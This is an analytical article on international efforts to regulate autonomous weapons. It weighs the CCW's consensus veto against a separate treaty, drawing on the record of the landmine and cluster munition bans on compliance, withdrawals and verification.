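Japan supports some regulation but wants to keep the talks in the CCW. In views it sent to the UN in May 2024, it said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement at all. It argued that in a severe security environment, rules work only if everyone concerned agrees to them, including the states that hold the advanced technology. It asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions. In September 2026 Japan again stressed that the CCW includes the major players, and South Korea warned that separate efforts would fragment the rules.

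In an analysis of Japan's interests, 日本時事新聞 warns that a protocol without Russia, North Korea and China would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. The United States, Japan's ally, also voted against it. The concern about unregulated neighbours is a strong reason to want those states in a treaty, but a weaker reason to stay in the CCW, where they can also refuse to join any protocol. The argument for staying works only if taking part in the talks makes them more likely to accept the result, or if a treaty without them is worth little.

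In den Bosch told the New York meeting that it was better to take longer and reach a consensus that included everybody than to settle for a quick fix with limited support among the main military states. He also said that the GGE had begun with a concern about the future and was now dealing with "a topic of today". Delay therefore gives armies time to buy more of these weapons, which will give them more reason to resist limits.

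### Treaty supporters who prefer a CCW protocol

Britain, France and Germany took different positions before the November conference. France and Germany had backed negotiations within the CCW in the 2025 United Nations working paper. In September 2026 France told the preparatory committee that the next mandate could be a negotiating one, but that it would help find whatever wording could win consensus. Britain did not sponsor the paper. In September it asked for a mandate that built on the GGE's results and could "command broad support", but it did not call for negotiations. None of these statements demanded a binding protocol, and all assumed that the work would stay in the CCW.

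Some governments that want binding rules also wanted to stay in the CCW. South Africa belonged to the core groups of both the Ottawa Process and the nuclear weapons ban, yet it cautioned against moving the subject outside the convention, which it thought would deepen divisions. In the same speech, it asked for a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland, another member of the Ottawa group, wanted a legally binding instrument within the CCW and was open to combining it with political commitments. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC, who have pressed for a treaty since 2023, described the Review Conference as the clearest path to negotiations.

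All these statements predate the conference's failure to open negotiations. According to Løvold, Belgium warned in October that such a failure "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW. The GGE's meeting in March 2027 should make it clearer whether the failure has changed South Africa's or Switzerland's position.

### The CCW's record

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned the weapon before it was used, is the best argument for the CCW. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it. Supporters of the CCW can fairly point out that none of the three has joined the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

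But states gave up little by accepting the laser ban. It covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and armies may still use others to measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors. The Pentagon had renounced blinding lasers a few weeks before the parties adopted the protocol. Autonomous weapons are a much broader category, and in den Bosch thinks many states, if not all, are deeply interested in acquiring some of their capabilities.

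The CCW's most recent protocol, adopted in 2003, deals with explosive remnants of war and bans no weapon. New Zealand reminded the preparatory committee that an attempt two decades ago to agree on a protocol for mines other than anti-personnel mines had failed, and complained that discussion of incendiary weapons had stalled in recent years.

The last serious attempt at a sixth protocol failed in 2011 because about 50 states blocked a text that would have permitted weapons already outlawed by the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States, Russia and China were willing to accept the text's limits on cluster munitions, which included a ban on those made before 1980. States can therefore use the veto to protect strong rules as well as to prevent them. The episode also shows that major military powers may accept some limits in the CCW after others have agreed on stricter ones elsewhere,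 although the limits they accepted here were far weaker than a ban.

### A way around the veto inside the CCW

Panama suggested in September that the parties explore Article 8 of the convention, an option that Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had mentioned in a working paper. Article 8 allows any party to propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states, so no single government could block it.

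The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. That would be just enough, but some of the 66 may be willing to negotiate only if the United States and Russia also agree.

Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. So Russia or the United States could probably still block the text on the last day. Supporters could then take the text to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did, but it would become a separate treaty instead of a CCW protocol.

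## Would a treaty without the main military powers work?

Any process that avoids the veto will probably produce a treaty that the United States and Russia do not join, and China may stay out too. Governments disagree mainly about whether such a treaty would be worth having. The bans on mines and cluster munitions provide nearly three decades of evidence on how countries that don't join behave and whether members keep to a ban when they feel threatened, but this evidence is useful only if autonomous weapons are similar enough to those weapons.

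### What states outside the bans have done

Each treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapon it covers. Campaign groups track the results in two yearly reports, Landmine Monitor and Cluster Munition Monitor. The cluster munition figures in the table come from Mines Action Canada's summary of the latest edition (2026). Most of the mine figures come from Landmine Monitor (2025). The casualty total comes from the 2026 edition, which the Associated Press covered in The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The number of parties comes from Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

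| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |
| Stocks that parties have destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929 (includes other unexploded ordnance) | 1,063 |
| Non-party governments using the weapon | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia (mid-2024 to October 2025) | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine (mid-2025 to mid-2026) |
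| Non-party states that produce it or have not ruled that out | 12 (2025) | 18 |

Members have mostly complied. Researchers have confirmed no use of cluster munitions by any party since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Compliance has been a little worse on mines, since Greece and Ukraine still held stocks in 2025, at least 15 years after their deadlines for destroying them.

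For a long time the United States was the best example of a ban influencing a state outside it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts that the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but for years behaved almost as if it had. It used no antipersonnel mines except in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, exported none until 2024 and paid more than any other country for clearing them. Of the 31 governments that had not joined by 2025, only four were on the Monitor's list of recent users, although few of the others were at war.

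Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) also cites, as a sign of the ban's influence, protests by Israel and Cambodia over the alleged use of cluster munitions against them. Neither country is a party to the ban. This is weak evidence, since a government under attack will protest about most weapons. Israel has meanwhile resumed producing cluster munitions under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense.

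The war in Ukraine provides most of the contrary evidence. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions extensively there, and Ukraine has used both. Cluster munitions killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*, a digest of the 2025 Monitor. In November and December 2024, the United States announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines, despite an export moratorium dating from 1992. In 2026, the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to send Ukraine cluster munitions.

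In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also dropped the limits on where American forces may use mines. His memo, *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025), lets regional commanders authorise mines anywhere in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances.

### How much of this the treaties caused

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can change what states in general regard as acceptable, which puts pressure even on powerful governments that refuse to join. American restraint on mines is one of his main examples. Historical evidence of this kind can show that officials took the treaty into account, but not what they would have done without it. The book also came out before the reversals of the 2020s.

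The American export moratorium began five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the campaign that led to the treaty may have. Later American policy changed with the president, while the treaty stayed the same. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration banned the production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines and promised to look for a way to join the treaty, as Just Security reported. Donald Trump cancelled that policy in 2020 because, the White House said, it could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". Joe Biden restored most of it in 2022, and Trump scrapped it again in 2025. The treaty gave sympathetic presidents a standard to aim for but did not restrain the others.

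Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and all except Argentina have joined the convention banning them, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025). Only one country outside the convention has therefore stopped production, and some members may have joined because they had already decided to stop.

Casualty totals are an even poorer measure of the treaties' effect. The total for mines and other ordnance rose by 650 between 2024 and 2025, and Syria accounts for 587 of that increase, largely because civilians returned to contaminated areas after the Assad government fell. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type.

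Hegseth's memo offers some support to defenders of the CCW. It repeatedly cites American obligations under the CCW's amended protocol on mines and never mentions the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States therefore still recognizes the weaker rules it joined, though it has ended its voluntary alignment with the stronger treaty. But some voluntary restraint also survived, since American forces may still use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days, even where the protocol does not require it.

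The bans probably somewhat influenced the exports, production and declared policy of states that did not join, in years when those governments had little need of the weapons. There is little sign that the bans restrained any of these states when they were fighting a major war.

### Whether members stay when threatened

In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five gave formal notice between late June and August. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025 and the other two early in 2026. The five withdrawals were the largest group of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so.

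All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the danger to their region as the reason. The ministers wanted their armed forces free to choose whatever weapons they might need to defend NATO's eastern flank. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland has since moved to restart domestic production, and *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to make millions of mines between them.

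The treaty does not allow a state to withdraw while in an armed conflict, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The 2026 Monitor nevertheless found that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines, according to an Al Jazeera story carried in Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026).

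Other members disagreed about how strongly to respond. At their meeting in December 2025, some acknowledged the five states' security concerns, while others denied that any military use of mines could outweigh the harm they do. In the final report, the members expressed "regret". New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Four of the governments behind this complaint later asked for a one-year negotiating mandate on autonomous weapons.

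Campaigners emphasise the states that have stayed or joined. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, and the mine-clearance charity MAG stresses in *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty* that the country did so while facing conflict. The research charity Action on Armed Violence warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) of civilian casualties and of damage to humanitarian protections built up over decades.

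The five states that have left the Mine Ban Treaty, a treaty with 166 parties, are all the NATO members that share a land border with Russia except Norway. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when Europe seemed much safer. Only one state has withdrawn from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but this offers limited reassurance because the other four that left the Mine Ban Treaty never joined it. In both treaties, the members with the most reason to want the weapon were the most likely to leave. However, no other party had left the Mine Ban Treaty by late November 2026, so the exits have not yet started a wider collapse.

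A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and members that withdrew could acquire the banned weapons faster. Finland needs factories to replace its mines, while a country that already owns drones with cameras and onboard computers might need little more than new software. Drafters could require a longer notice period for withdrawal than the six months in the Mine Ban Treaty, but frontline states might then refuse to join.

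### A function rather than an object

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the campaigns on blinding lasers, mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. They concluded that the campaigners had copied a strategy that suited the earlier cases but was unlikely to work in this one. Part of the problem is that autonomy is a function engineers can add to many different weapons, whereas a mine is an object people can photograph, count and destroy.

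Drones in Ukraine show how small the difference between an autonomous weapon system and other weapons can be. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian drones. A pilot picks the target, and the drone then follows and hits it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system, but it would become one if the software also chose the target, and it might look exactly the same.

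The Mine Ban Treaty defines its weapon partly by function, as a ban on autonomous weapons would. It bans mines that the victim sets off, but allows soldiers to detonate some of the same devices by remote control. Autonomy is harder to ban because it can appear in many kinds of weapons and an army can easily switch it on.

Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2020) proposed that states regulate how people and machines share decisions, through a general duty of human control, instead of listing forbidden weapons. The treaty that campaigners now want partly follows this approach. Under a general duty, there would still be a dispute over how much control is enough.

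### Checking compliance

Neither earlier ban has a standing inspectorate. Members report on their own stocks and clearance work, and campaign groups compare those reports with evidence from battlefields. They can do this because mines and bomblets leave remains. Cluster Munition Monitor identified North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025, though it could not tell whether Russian or North Korean troops had fired them. After cluster munitions were used in northern Mali in May 2026, researchers could confirm the weapon but not who had used it.

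Compliance would be harder to verify for autonomous weapons than for mines. The wreck of a drone may contain a camera and a processor capable of choosing targets, but investigators could not tell from these whether a person approved the strike. Members also could not prove their good faith the way 94 states did with their mines, by blowing up millions of them in front of witnesses.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would keep a tamper-proof record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. They would publish only a short code computed from the record. If anyone altered the record afterwards, it would no longer match the code. After a suspicious strike, investigators could ask for the full record and check it against the code.

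The scheme lets states keep military secrets until somebody has a reason to ask for them, but it works only if the state hands over the record and the original entry was honest. It could help members trust each other, though it would do almost nothing to expose a non-party that kept no records or refused to share them.

Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that the existing bans work among their members without inspectors. But those bans relied on outsiders being able to check physical evidence, and members had less to gain by cheating than they would under a ban on autonomous weapons.

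### Military value

*Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a 1996 ICRC study of the weapon's use in past wars, concluded that mines had only limited military value. Military officers from many countries endorsed it, which made the ban easier to accept. Hegseth's memo, by contrast, calls mines a "force multiplier" that slows an enemy and needs fewer soldiers. Governments' fear of a large land war has grown since 1996 while the weapon has changed little, which suggests that judgements about military value depend heavily on the threat.

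To join a ban on autonomous weapons, governments would have to give up weapons they already expect to matter. The incentive to build them is clear, because a drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and one soldier can launch many of them. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian strike drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using onboard AI. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and such drones were still uncommon in late 2026.

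Competition makes the absence of the main military powers a bigger problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons than for one on landmines. Laying mines does not help an army much against an enemy's minefield, which it needs equipment to clear. But if it faces hundreds of autonomous drones, it may be unable to respond quickly enough when a person has to approve every shot. This is an argument for autonomous defences against incoming drones and missiles, though it does not show that an army also needs autonomous weapons that target people.

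### The short record of victims

The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions could point to people the weapons had maimed, often years after the fighting stopped. Yearly casualty counts still keep attention on both treaties. Nobody publishes a comparable count for autonomous weapons. Even if their use grows, the families of those killed may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

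States banned blinding lasers before there were victims, but they gave up much less than they would by banning autonomous weapons. Campaigners also argue from dignity that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even when the person is a soldier and the attack would otherwise be lawful. This argument does not depend on the number of casualties. In an earlier article, Rosert and Sauer urged campaigners to give it priority over the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which better technology might weaken. The dignity argument avoids that risk, but it probably moves the public less than a survivor's testimony does.

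### A narrower ban on systems that target people

One way to reduce these difficulties is to prohibit less. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The mine ban set a precedent, because it covers mines designed for people and leaves those designed for vehicles legal.

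A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to explain than a standard of "meaningful human control", and it fits the dignity argument well. It would still allow missile defences and drones that attack only radars or tanks. It would also give engineers a clearer rule, since they could not use software to recognise people and select them as targets.

Compliance with a narrower ban, covering only autonomous weapons that target people, would not be much easier to check, because a programmer could restore the forbidden target category in an update. The line between targeting people and targeting equipment is also awkward in practice, since a drone that attacks trucks will kill any soldiers or civilians inside without classifying them as people. Military value may again be the largest obstacle. Armies in Ukraine already use piloted drones to hunt individual soldiers, and governments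 that want to automate that task would give up almost as much under the narrower ban as under the broad one. Governments interested mainly in air defence or attacks on equipment could accept it more easily.

### If the developers stayed out

Critics think a treaty without the main developers would restrain only countries that never intended to build the weapons. This criticism partly applies to the mine ban, since states with large stockpiles remain outside it (DevelopmentAid, *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*, 2026).

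Members could try to pressure the developers by cutting off supplies. The treaty could forbid members' companies to provide parts, software or money for prohibited weapons. That would be harder than stopping trade in finished mines, because many of the parts have civilian uses. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U ran on a commercially available Nvidia computer module.

Alliances create another difficulty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions allows its members to fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions. NATO governments would probably insist on a similar clause for autonomous weapons, because they plan to fight alongside American forces. Such a clause would make joining easier, but it would also let members benefit from weapons they had renounced.

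A treaty would more plausibly restrain states that do not yet have these weapons, since most of them would lose little by renouncing them now. If it worked as well among its members as the cluster munitions ban has, fewer armies would acquire autonomous weapons and manufacturers would have fewer customers. It would do little to protect people from Russian or American weapons, or from armed groups that build their own. Such groups used mines in ten countries that belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty during the period covered by the 2025 Monitor.
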